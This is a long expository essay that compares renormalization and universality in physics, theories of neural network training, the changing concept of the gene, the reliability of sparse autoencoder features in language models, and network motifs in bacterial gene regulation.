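Repeating such a step and following how the interactions change is called renormalization. It is harder in two or three dimensions, because removing spins creates interactions between spins that were not neighbours before. The description then needs a list of interaction strengths, and according to MIT, most of the approximations that keep the list short are uncontrolled. A new fixed point also appears, representing a magnet exactly at its critical temperature, where the pattern of up and down regions looks the same at every magnification. A small deviation from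 this temperature grows with every step. Most differences between materials, such as the exact form of the forces between atoms, shrink instead, so they have no effect on large-scale behaviour near the critical temperature.

Systems that approach the same fixed point form a universality class. Which class a system belongs to depends mainly on its number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered. A fluid can therefore share a class with a magnet. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the magnetisation M of such a magnet follows the law

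M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

and the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour follows the same law with the same exponent β. Mean-field theory gives β = 1/2. For the three-dimensional Ising class, the renormalization calculation in *Minimally subtracted six loop renormalization of O(n)-symmetric φ⁴ theory and critical exponents* (2017) gives 0.3260, with an uncertainty of 0.0005. Measurements on fluids collected in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* include 0.324, 0.327 and 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002.

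The first two results agree with the prediction, but the third differs from it by several times its error. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025), a review of a newer way to calculate these exponents, says the accuracy of the experiments is not outstanding. Liquid helium, which belongs to a different class, allows a more precise test. A microgravity experiment measured its heat capacity exponent as −0.0127, while simulations combined with series calculations give −0.0151, each with an error of 0.0003. The theory clearly groups these very different materials correctly, though some of the finer numbers remain unsettled.

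Renormalization explains what water and carbon dioxide have in common near their critical points. It doesn't predict the temperatures of those points, 647 K for water and 304 K for carbon dioxide, which differ because of the fluids' molecules.

### Reduction without reconstruction

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known case that knowing the laws of the parts is not enough. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe.

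Anderson's first example was ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base, which turns the pyramid inside out about thirty billion times a second. A state that never changes must therefore be an equal mixture of both pyramids, which makes it as symmetrical as the underlying laws. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it inverts at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, never inverts, so a left-handed one stays left-handed. The same laws govern all three molecules, but describing sugar as a symmetrical mixture would miss its handedness. When a system's state lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it, physicists call the symmetry broken. This also happens in crystals and magnets, and it becomes mathematically sharp only in the limit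 of infinitely many particles.

Anderson pointed out that physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in certain cold materials, thirty years before they managed it. The delay is good evidence that such behaviour is hard to discover by starting from those laws. It doesn't rule out a reductive explanation, and the one physicists eventually found describes how electrons form pairs. Anderson expected building up from the parts to be nearly impossible but taking wholes apart to be fruitful, and he counted the reduction of genetics to biochemistry as a success. He also doubted that the simplest cases in physics were a useful parallel for the complexity of biology or culture.

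The philosopher Robert Batterman makes the stronger claim that the renormalization explanation of universality is not a reduction. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer large enough to solve the quantum equations for a material. Physicists could get the correct exponent from it and still not know why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. Solving the equations for water and then for carbon dioxide would give matching exponents without explaining why they match. Renormalization explains the match by showing that the differences between the two fluids shrink.

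Alexander Reutlinger and Marc Lange replied that this is an ordinary explanation by common features, in which the systems behave alike because they share a dimension and a symmetry. Batterman answered that someone still has to show why those features matter and the others don't. He is right, but showing this is compatible with reduction. In the one-dimensional chain, every step of the demonstration follows from the rule for neighbouring spins.

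Infinity is the harder issue, because the fixed point for a critical system exists only if correlations extend without limit. That requires an infinite system, and every real magnet is finite. Batterman concludes that the explanation cannot be derived from the theory of a finite collection of atoms, although he grants that this theory correctly describes what fluids consist of. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, accept for the sake of argument that the explanation needs fixed points, but regard them as mathematical instruments that one can use without believing in infinite magnets. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, likewise argue that a large finite system has an incipient singularity. Roughly, its heat capacity rises to a peak that gets taller and narrower as the system grows, without ever becoming infinite.

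*Universality Reduced* (Franklin, 2019) uses facts about molecules to explain why a theory of infinite systems works for a finite fluid. At the critical point, turning liquid into vapour takes no extra energy, and a slight change in pressure produces a huge change in volume. Nothing then stops a bubble from growing, so bubbles of all sizes appear and scatter light, turning a clear fluid milky. The fluid looks alike across a wide but finite range of magnifications, which is enough for renormalization to work as an approximation. Franklin concludes that facts about molecules justify the renormalization explanation but should not replace it, because it is simpler and covers more systems. His account is heuristic, but it fits the calculations better than either extreme does. Physicists can derive from the rules for the parts that most facts about the parts make no difference, which gives them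 good reason to leave those facts out.

### Disordered magnets

In the Ising chain, every pair of neighbours interacts with the same strength. The weights in a neural network all differ, so a closer comparison is with a spin glass, such as copper with manganese atoms scattered through it. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite ways, in no regular pattern. Theorists model this by drawing each interaction at random and then holding it fixed.

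A chain already shows how much a collective theory can say about such a system. Suppose that a spin has interactions K₁ and K₂ with its two neighbours. Singh and Singh show that removing it leaves an interaction K′ between those neighbours such that

tanh K′ = tanh K₁ × tanh K₂

The correlation between the two ends of a chain is therefore the product of tanh K over all the links. In a chain of ten links, each with K = 1 or K = −1 at random, the size of the correlation is always 0.76¹⁰, or about 0.07. Its sign depends on whether the number of negative links is even or odd, so reversing any one link reverses the sign. Someone who knows only how the links were chosen can predict the size but needs the actual list of links to predict the sign.

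Real spin glasses also contain loops of interactions that cannot all be satisfied at once. If the interactions among three spins favour opposite directions for every pair, at least one pair must still point the same way. Collective theory still works well. In a standard model in which every spin interacts with every other at random, Giorgio Parisi's solution gives the lowest energy per spin as about −0.763, in units of the typical interaction strength. The lowest energy per spin of almost every large sample is close to that value. But the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy differs from sample to sample, and finding it requires knowing that sample's interactions and, in general, a very long search.

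The same mathematics applies to a simple neural network. In 1982, John Hopfield proposed a model of memory in which an Ising-like network stores patterns in the interactions between its neurons. Three years later, physicists calculated that a network of N neurons can recall up to about 0.138N random patterns with few errors. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold about 138 such patterns, and the theory predicts this limit without specifying which patterns the network stores.

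### Theories of training

Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse statistics for modern networks. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, would start from the equations of training, and parts of it already exist.

One part treats a layer of neurons as infinitely wide. Theorists then follow the distribution of neurons as a whole, much as they follow the distribution of speeds in a gas. The result depends on how strongly they scale down the network's output as the width n grows. If they divide it by √n, each weight barely moves during training, and the network f stays close to a linear function of its weights θ:

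f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here x is the input and θ₀ denotes the starting weights. Theorists call this regime lazy. They can calculate the expected error on new data in it, and experiments match the calculation closely. But a lazy network hardly changes its internal activations, so it doesn't learn new features. The theory therefore often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need.

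Dividing by n instead forces the weights to move further, and features form. An experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce shows the contrast in a finite network. A network of 200 neurons was trained to imitate a network of three. With a small multiplier on the output, the 200 neurons turned until they clustered around the directions of those three. They barely moved when the multiplier was 300 times larger, although the loss still fell.

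Engineers can use this second kind of limit to adjust training as a network gets wider so that the best learning rate, the step size η, stays nearly constant. They can then find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. The method works better than the theory can yet explain, because the theory assumes widths far larger than those of real models.

Another success concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the steepest direction. Near a minimum with curvature λ, one training step multiplies the distance x from the minimum by a fixed factor:

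x → (1 − ηλ)x

If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that compute each step from all the training data, training typically doesn't fail when the curvature reaches this threshold. The sharpness climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. It stops climbing because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists can't yet explain quantitatively why it climbs in realistic networks.

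Scaling laws predict the quantity that AI companies care about most, the loss on new data. For a family of similar networks, the loss falls as a power of the number of weights N, with c and α as constants fitted to experiments:

L(N) ≈ (c/N)^α

Similar laws hold for the amounts of data and computation. In a 2020 study of language models by Jared Kaplan and others, α was about 0.076 for the number of weights, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 16 per cent lower. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used such a fit to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the network's design. Similarly, before renormalization, physicists had measured critical exponents but could not derive them.

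Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, predicts how a learner trades accuracy against complexity. It assumes a Bayesian learner, one that spreads its belief over all possible weights according to how well they explain the data. For n examples, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss in that region and λ (here not a curvature) measures its complexity. Suppose that a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 5, and a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 20. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 14,400 examples and then switches to the complicated one. The theory also predicts that the learner's average excess error on new data is about λ/n. Both formulas become exact as n grows, but only for Bayesian learners. Some interpretability researchers use the theory to explain why real networks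 acquire abilities in sudden stages, which assumes that ordinary training behaves similarly. How far it does is an open question.

The programme's unifying belief is that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. They say it would be refuted if finite size gave a network a benefit it could not get in any other way. Physicists can calculate how a finite magnet departs from the infinite theory, but nobody can yet do so in general for a large language model.

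No one has sorted neural networks into universality classes in the physicists' sense, either. Interpretability researchers have their own universality hypothesis, that separately trained networks learn similar features and circuits. There is some evidence that the internal representations of language models and vision models become more alike as the models improve, though the strength of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Even a perfect match would not by itself establish a universality class, because that requires showing which differences between networks become irrelevant and why.

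### Specific knowledge

The main objection to all these theories is that their averages discard the specific knowledge a trained network contains. Exchanging two identical molecules in a gas changes nothing, but people care whether a language model has learned the capital of France.

This objection applies most strongly to scaling laws. Suppose a fact matters for one word in a million, and learning it reduces the loss on that word from 10 to 0. The average loss then falls by only 0.00001, which is too little to notice. Two models can therefore have the same loss but have learned different facts, so average loss is the wrong measure for checking whether a model has learned a particular fact about how to make a weapon.

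The objection is weaker against infinite-width theories, because a distribution can preserve what a single average loses. In the experiment with 200 neurons, someone who knew only the distribution of their directions would see three clusters and could work out what the network had learned. The distribution is enough here because many neurons did the same job. It would not reveal knowledge that depends on a few unusual neurons, because they make up a vanishing share of a very wide layer.

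Anderson came close to the same problem in 1972. He compared DNA to a line of type, because its spacing is regular enough for a cell to read but its elements vary from place to place. A theory of crystals can explain the regular spacing of the letters but not their order. Anderson suggested that such structures are essential to life, and they may be one reason why the methods of physics have worked better on magnets than on organisms.

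Defenders of learning mechanics largely accept the objection. Simon and colleagues say that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they expect it to help by explaining how mechanisms form. The clearest example is a network with its nonlinear functions removed, for which Andrew Saxe and others solved the equations of training in 2014. Such a network learns separate patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs. If a pattern has strength s in the data, and the network has so far learned an amount u of it, then in a two-layer network u grows at a rate proportional to

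u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is tiny, then rapid, and it stops when u reaches s. A pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. The network therefore learns patterns one after another, strongest first, with a sudden improvement each time. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones, although no equally general solution exists for them.

Interpretability researchers could use a theory like this to predict which mechanisms will form, and when in training. They could also use it to test assumptions they now take on trust, such as that features correspond to directions or that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network. But even in the solved case, the equation needs the strength of each pattern in the training data as an input, and it doesn't specify what the pattern means. Researchers still have to test or examine a particular model to find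 out whether it has learned a specific dangerous fact.

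## Concept history and replication: genes and features as units

Anyone who examines a network part by part has to decide what counts as a part. Interpretability researchers have moved from neurons to directions to the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and two SAEs trained on the same network can still yield different features. Geneticists redefined the gene in almost every decade of the twentieth century while their science flourished, so revising a unit doesn't by itself show that the unit isn't real. Whether the revisions count as evidence against the unit depends on what forced researchers to make them.

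### A gene with three roles

When Gregor Mendel crossed peas that differed in one trait, the recessive form disappeared in the first generation and returned in a quarter of the second, so whatever carried it had not blended away. In 1909 Wilhelm Johannsen named these hereditary factors genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he wanted a word that implied no theory of what they were. A gene was simply "something" in the gametes that helps determine a property of the organism.

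Morgan's experiments with fruit flies showed that genes have physical locations on chromosomes. The further apart two genes lie on a chromosome, the more often they are separated when partner chromosomes swap pieces. In 1913 Sturtevant used this to arrange genes in a line on the first genetic map. Gerstein and colleagues (2007), in *What Is a Gene, Post-ENCODE?*, compare genes in this picture to beads on a string.

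In 1941, George Beadle and Edward Tatum looked for bread mould mutants that could grow only when given a particular substance, and found that a mutation could disable a single step in a chemical pathway. Each such step needs an enzyme, a protein that speeds up one reaction, so biologists adopted the phrase "one gene, one enzyme". They later changed this to "one gene, one polypeptide", a polypeptide being a single chain of amino acids.

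Geneticists had come to treat the gene as the unit that mutates, the unit that chromosomes exchange, and the unit that performs a function. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer found that these were not the same unit. He worked with viruses that infect bacteria, which let him map mutations more finely than anyone could in flies. To find the units of function, he adapted the geneticists' crossing test by putting two mutant viruses into one bacterium to see whether they made up for each other's defects. Benzer found many separate mutations within a single functional unit, and viruses could exchange DNA at points between those mutations. He called the unit of function the "cistron", the unit of mutation the "muton" and the unit of recombination the "recon", though only "cistron" caught on. A muton could be as small as one letter of DNA.

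### Split and overlapping genes

During the 1960s biologists worked out how cells translate genes into proteins. Each group of three letters stands for one amino acid or for a stop signal. Once biologists could also read long stretches of DNA, they began using computers to find genes by searching for a run of these triplets between a start signal and a stop signal. For many purposes, they treated that run as the gene. The definition had exceptions from the beginning, because cells use some RNA molecules directly, without making protein from them.

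A larger problem appeared in 1977, when biologists found that a gene need not be a continuous stretch of DNA. In animals and plants, the cell often cuts segments called introns out of the RNA copy and joins the remaining segments, called exons. By joining different selections of exons, a cell can make several proteins from one gene, and some cells join pieces of RNA from different chromosomes. Other genes overlap. Cells make two unrelated proteins from the human gene *CDKN2A*, which helps to suppress tumours, by grouping some of the same letters into different triplets.

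Regulation also made it hard to say where a gene begins and ends. A cell may need a control region far away on the chromosome to switch a gene on, and one textbook defined a gene as all the DNA necessary for making its product, which would seem to include such regions. Even counting genes required a convention, so when researchers bet on how many genes humans have, the organisers had to rule that all the proteins made by rearranging one set of exons counted as a single gene.

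The ENCODE project, short for Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, set out to catalogue every functional element in human DNA. Its pilot study, published in 2007, covered 1 per cent of the genome. Only about half of the spliced RNA detected came from known genes. In more than half of 399 well-studied protein-coding genes checked in twelve tissues, cells sometimes began transcription upstream of the known starting point, occasionally two or three genes away. Protein-coding genes and their untranslated regions contained only about 40 per cent of the evolutionarily conserved bases. Another 20 per cent or so lay in known regulatory regions, and the remaining 40 per cent had no known role.

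Gerstein and colleagues proposed to define a gene as "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". To apply this definition, one traces each finished protein and working RNA molecule back to the DNA that encodes it. Proteins whose coding DNA overlaps belong to one gene. "Coherent" means that one groups proteins and RNA molecules separately. Defining a gene as any group of overlapping RNA copies would merge large parts of chromosomes into single genes.

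They illustrate the rule with a region from which a cell makes five proteins and one functional RNA. The proteins fall into three groups whose coding DNA doesn't overlap, so the region has three protein-coding genes. The RNA counts as a fourth gene, although its DNA overlaps with two of the others. Control regions are not part of any gene, since one region may regulate several genes and one gene may have several control regions. *CDKN2A* remains a single gene because the coding DNA for its two unrelated proteins overlaps.

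This definition is based partly on discoveries and partly on practical conventions. Gerstein and colleagues wanted a rule that would keep existing genes as genes, work for every organism and allow biologists to count genes. They acknowledge that it shifts the question from what a gene is to what a function is. Some of the RNA that ENCODE detected may be harmless noise, but it is nearly impossible to show that a piece of RNA does nothing. The amount detected also depended heavily on the threshold researchers set for a signal.

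### Several gene concepts at once

Some philosophers and biologists concluded that the word "gene" was no longer useful. Philip Kitcher wrote in 1992 that "a gene is whatever a competent biologist chooses to call a gene". Thomas Fogle wanted biologists to drop the term and refer to exons, introns and the other segments by name. The links between genes and traits were already many-to-many, as David Hull had objected, and now the links between genes and stretches of DNA looked many-to-many too.

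The philosopher Lenny Moss argued that biologists use two concepts of the gene, each sound on its own. A gene-P is a difference in DNA that predicts a difference in a trait, as when a doctor speaks of a gene for a disease. Its exact sequence may not matter, since many different mutations can damage a gene. A gene-D is a particular stretch of DNA that serves as a template for making RNA and proteins. It may be active in many tissues and contribute to many traits, so its sequence doesn't reveal a single trait that it is for. The sickle allele is a gene-P for sickle cell disease, while the gene that codes for the affected component of haemoglobin is a gene-D. Moss thought confusion arose when people merged the two concepts and imagined a piece of DNA that contains the instructions for a trait such as blue eyes.

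Kenneth Waters answered the sceptics by treating "gene" as an incomplete expression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a molecular gene is always a gene for a certain sequence in a certain product, made in a certain kind of cell. The gene for the first RNA copy includes the introns, but the gene for the finished protein does not. Biologists who disagree about whether introns belong to "the gene" may have different products in mind.

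The historian Evelyn Fox Keller defended the vagueness of the word "gene". It lets researchers who run different experiments talk to one another, because none of them has tied the term too closely to a single method. They can also change a gene and get a definite, repeatable effect without claiming that the gene directs the organism's development.

Scientific practice largely supports this pragmatic reply. A survey of biologists found that different subfields prefer different gene concepts. Database curators need a standard way to label sequences, while plant breeders can work with differences in traits. Biologists also use the concepts together. Marcel Weber found that biologists studying the genes that organise the fruit fly embryo first located them with the classical concept and only then isolated the DNA.

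Geneticists could work with several concepts of the gene because each came with tests that other laboratories could repeat. It also helped that they could usually specify which DNA sequence they meant, even when they disagreed about whether to call it a gene.

### From neurons to latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the canonical units that many interpretability researchers hoped to find. These units would be unique, with no equally good alternative set; complete, leaving no feature out; and atomic, meaning that none would break down into smaller ones. Researchers first tried individual neurons, but too many are polysemantic. Directions avoid that problem, but a space contains infinitely many of them, so researchers need a way to select the few that matter.

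A sparse autoencoder selects them by compression. Let h be the list of activations at some point in the network. The SAE first turns it into a list z, with one number for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

It then uses z to rebuild the activations as closely as it can:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and σ makes every entry of z zero or positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its latent is. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the loss

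L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty for using many latents at once, often the sum of the entries of z, and λ is the penalty's weight, which the researcher chooses. In a common variant called TopK, the SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

This loss has no term for what the network does with h afterwards. An SAE finds a short description of the activations, and researchers hope that the features in it are the features the network uses. The features also depend on how many latents the researchers choose.

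### Larger dictionaries

In an SAE with a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one broader latent, which researchers call feature splitting. In an early example, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. If splitting were the only effect of making an SAE larger, a larger SAE would show the same features in finer detail.

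Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Then they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which now contributed to the reconstruction twice.

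The outcome depended mostly on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the small SAE was below 0.7 tended to help. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, not just coarser.

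To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", to rebuild the directions of the first SAE's 49,152 latents from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They also gave another language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

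This is good evidence that many latents share components, but weaker evidence that the network builds its representation of Einstein from them. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the test did not involve intervening on the network's activations, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

The loss gives a reason to expect compound latents. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would activate two to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, and would activate only one. If the penalty counts active latents, the larger SAE halves it, although it represents no colour or shape that the smaller one could not.

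Splitting can occur even when the underlying features have no finer parts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with a thousand latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. A researcher who saw only the larger dictionary might have wrongly concluded that the data had a hierarchy of features.

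### Absorption

A related error can leave gaps in what a latent detects. Suppose a network has one feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "short", so the second never occurs without the first. Let their directions be perpendicular unit vectors, w₁ and w₂. The activations are then w₁ for most S-words and w₁ + w₂ for "short".

The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. On "short" both are active with strength 1, and the penalty is 2. But there is a cheaper dictionary. Let the second latent stand for the combined direction w₁ + w₂, and let the first respond to w₁ minus w₂. On "short", the first latent's activity is

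(w₁ − w₂) · (w₁ + w₂) = 1 − 1 = 0

The second latent alone rebuilds w₁ + w₂ exactly, at a penalty of 1. For every other S-word, the first latent works as before. In a text with 100 S-words, 10 of them "short", the total penalty falls from 110 to 100, with no reconstruction error in either case. If every direction must have length 1, as many SAEs require, the second latent must have a strength of √2 (about 1.41), still less than the earlier penalty of 2.

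Researchers call this absorption because the narrower latent has absorbed part of the broader one's function. Someone who inspects the broader latent will see it respond to S-words and call it an S-word detector, but it misses "short". Absorption occurs in this example without superposition, since the two directions don't overlap. The example compares only a few candidate dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary always shows absorption.

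Chanin and others found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. As Shi and colleagues report, a latent that was good at detecting words beginning with S did not respond to "short", while a latent for "short" did. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's score for S as the word's first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. This is strong evidence, but only for one latent in one SAE. Chanin and others also estimated absorption rates of up to about 35 per cent across many SAEs, but these estimates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only spelling.

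### Training the same SAE again

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which are determined by a seed. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same model and data, differing only in their seed, can learn substantially different features. Leask and colleagues found more agreement between two SAEs of 3,072 latents trained with different seeds, where 94 per cent of the latents in one had a match in the other.

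Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which latents come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and took one SAE as the reference. For each of its latents they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

reappearance rate = number of SAEs with a match / 95

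The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so matches with a similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, are very unlikely to be accidents.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. To make the comparison fair, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, since unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

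However, the unstable latents together occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they occupied much the same region, called a subspace, in every run, so they were not simply noise. A subspace can be stable even when the directions used to describe it are not. On a flat map, for example, one surveyor may describe positions by distances north and east, and another by distances north-east and north-west. Both describe the same area, although they share no axis.

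Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this could produce the pattern they saw. They generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, though the SAEs recovered shared structure in that region. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

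With more training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Changing the type of SAE made a much bigger difference. An SAE with the older penalty on the sum of activations had almost no unstable latents, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE that used about as many latents at a time.

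By contrast, most of the stable latents disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights. Stability therefore reflects something the network gained from training, whereas people's descriptions of latents may not, since they can sound plausible even for an untrained network.

### Unreal units, multiple units and artefacts

Benzer's work is evidence against the classical gene as a single unit. With finer measurements, he found that the roles it was supposed to combine belong to stretches of DNA of different sizes. The DNA was real, but the indivisible gene, pictured as a bead on a string, was not. Polysemantic neurons are the nearest parallel in networks, because a neuron is a real component that often fails to carry the single meaning researchers wanted it to carry. A latent that appears in one SAE and almost no others, and whose removal changes little, has less support as a unit than either the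 classical gene or the neuron. Nothing outside that SAE singles out its direction, so an explanation of the network should not rest on it, though the subspace around it may still be worth studying.

Moss's two kinds of gene, here the sickle allele and the haemoglobin gene, are both legitimate units, and a doctor or a biochemist can use whichever one they need. Latents for base64 and for digits in base64 could similarly be a broader and a narrower category that the network uses for different purposes, but showing this requires evidence that they have different effects. In GPT-2 Small, one SAE spread a single binary fact about a name's position over at least ten latents, and Shi and colleagues found no study showing that such latents play separate roles.

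The same test applies to the directions within a shared subspace. If later layers respond only to the subspace as a whole, every set of axes is equally good. If they respond to particular directions, one set is right and the others are misleading. Reconstruction can't identify the right set, because all the sets rebuild the activations about equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this kind of problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which requires a magnet because the two look and weigh the same. The equivalent test for a network is to change the activations along different directions and see which changes alter its behaviour in distinct ways.

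Absorption and the splitting in Makelov's data are both artefacts of the tool, because in both cases the true features are known and the loss is lower for a different answer. Dependence on the seed is at least partly an artefact, since it nearly disappears with another type of SAE on the same network. ENCODE had a milder version of this problem, because the amount of RNA it detected depended on the threshold.

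An artefact can still be perfectly reproducible. The penalty rewards absorption in every run, so ninety-six SAEs might all have an S-word latent that misses "short". Likewise, in Baetu's imagined case, repeating the crosses would never have corrected the geneticists' count of genes. Agreement between seeds shows that a result doesn't depend on the random initialisation, but detecting an error built into the method requires a different kind of test. For "short", that test was to remove individual latents and measure the effect on spelling.

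Leask and colleagues recommend giving up, for now, on finding a single correct dictionary and choosing an SAE size that suits the task. The history of the gene supports this advice up to a point, since Morgan's students made good predictions long before anyone could say what a gene was. But the students could check their predictions by counting the next generation of flies. Someone who uses a latent to watch for deception needs a comparable check, especially for unusual kinds of deception, which the SAE may represent with a separate, narrower latent.

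## Statistical surveys: recurring circuits in gene networks and trained models

Once researchers have settled on units, they can look for repeated patterns in how the units connect. If a few small circuits recur throughout a network, understanding one copy helps in understanding the others, which makes a large network easier to explain part by part. Biologists have searched gene networks for such circuits by counting them. Interpretability researchers have mostly studied instead whether separately trained networks end up with the same circuits.

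### Counting loops in a bacterium

A wiring pattern can be common just because a network has many connections, or because a few of its nodes have very many. Biologists therefore call a pattern a network motif only if it occurs far more often than in comparable random networks. *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) introduced the method with a map of 424 operons and 577 interactions. An operon is a group of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into a single RNA molecule. Each interaction was drawn as an arrow from an operon that encodes a transcription factor to an operon which that factor directly regulates.

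They listed every connected group of three or four operons and sorted the groups by their wiring. Then they generated 1,000 random networks in which every operon kept its number of incoming and outgoing arrows. One way to do this is to take two arrows, A → B and C → D, replace them with A → D and C → B, and repeat until the wiring is thoroughly mixed. A transcription factor that regulates fifty operons still regulates fifty afterwards, though mostly different ones. Researchers usually express the result as a z-score:

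z = (N − μ)/σ

Here N is the count in the real network, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the counts in the random ones.

The only three-node pattern that was overrepresented was the feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y, and X and Y both regulate Z. The loop is coherent if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its effect through Y, and incoherent if the signs differ. Shen-Orr and colleagues found 34 coherent loops, against 4.4 ± 3 in the random networks (z ≈ 10), and six incoherent loops, against 2.5 ± 2. The excess of loops remained highly significant when they removed or rearranged a quarter of the connections.

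Apart from operons that regulate themselves, the map contained no feedback loops. This absence alone doesn't show a design principle, because more than 80 per cent of the random networks also lacked such loops.

### A filter for short signals

Shen-Orr and colleagues proposed a function for the coherent loop in which X and Y are both activators and Z needs both of them. When a signal switches X on, the cell starts making Y at once, but Z has to wait until enough Y has built up. In their model, the cell makes Y at a constant rate and loses it in proportion to its concentration:

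dY/dt = 1 − Y

Time is in units of protein lifetimes. Starting from zero, the solution is

Y(t) = 1 − e⁻ᵗ

The cell starts making Z when Y reaches a threshold of 0.5, at t = ln 2, or about 0.69 lifetimes. A signal that lasts half a lifetime raises Y only to 0.39, so the cell makes no Z. A signal that lasts a whole lifetime leaves 0.31 lifetimes for making Z, which reaches 26 per cent of its maximum.

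Production of Z requires both X and Y, so it stops as soon as the signal ends and X switches off, however much Y is left. In a simple chain, where X activates Y and only Y activates Z, production would continue for up to another 0.69 lifetimes while Y decayed to the threshold. The loop therefore filters out brief signals without delaying shutdown.

*E. coli* has a loop of this kind for using the sugar arabinose. When glucose runs short, the cell makes a small molecule, cAMP, which activates the transcription factor CRP. CRP is X, a second transcription factor, AraC, is Y, and the genes for digesting arabinose are Z. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, exposed bacteria to sudden changes in cAMP and tracked the genes' activity with a fluorescent protein. The genes responded slowly when cAMP changed in one direction and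 rapidly when it changed in the other, matching the model's prediction.

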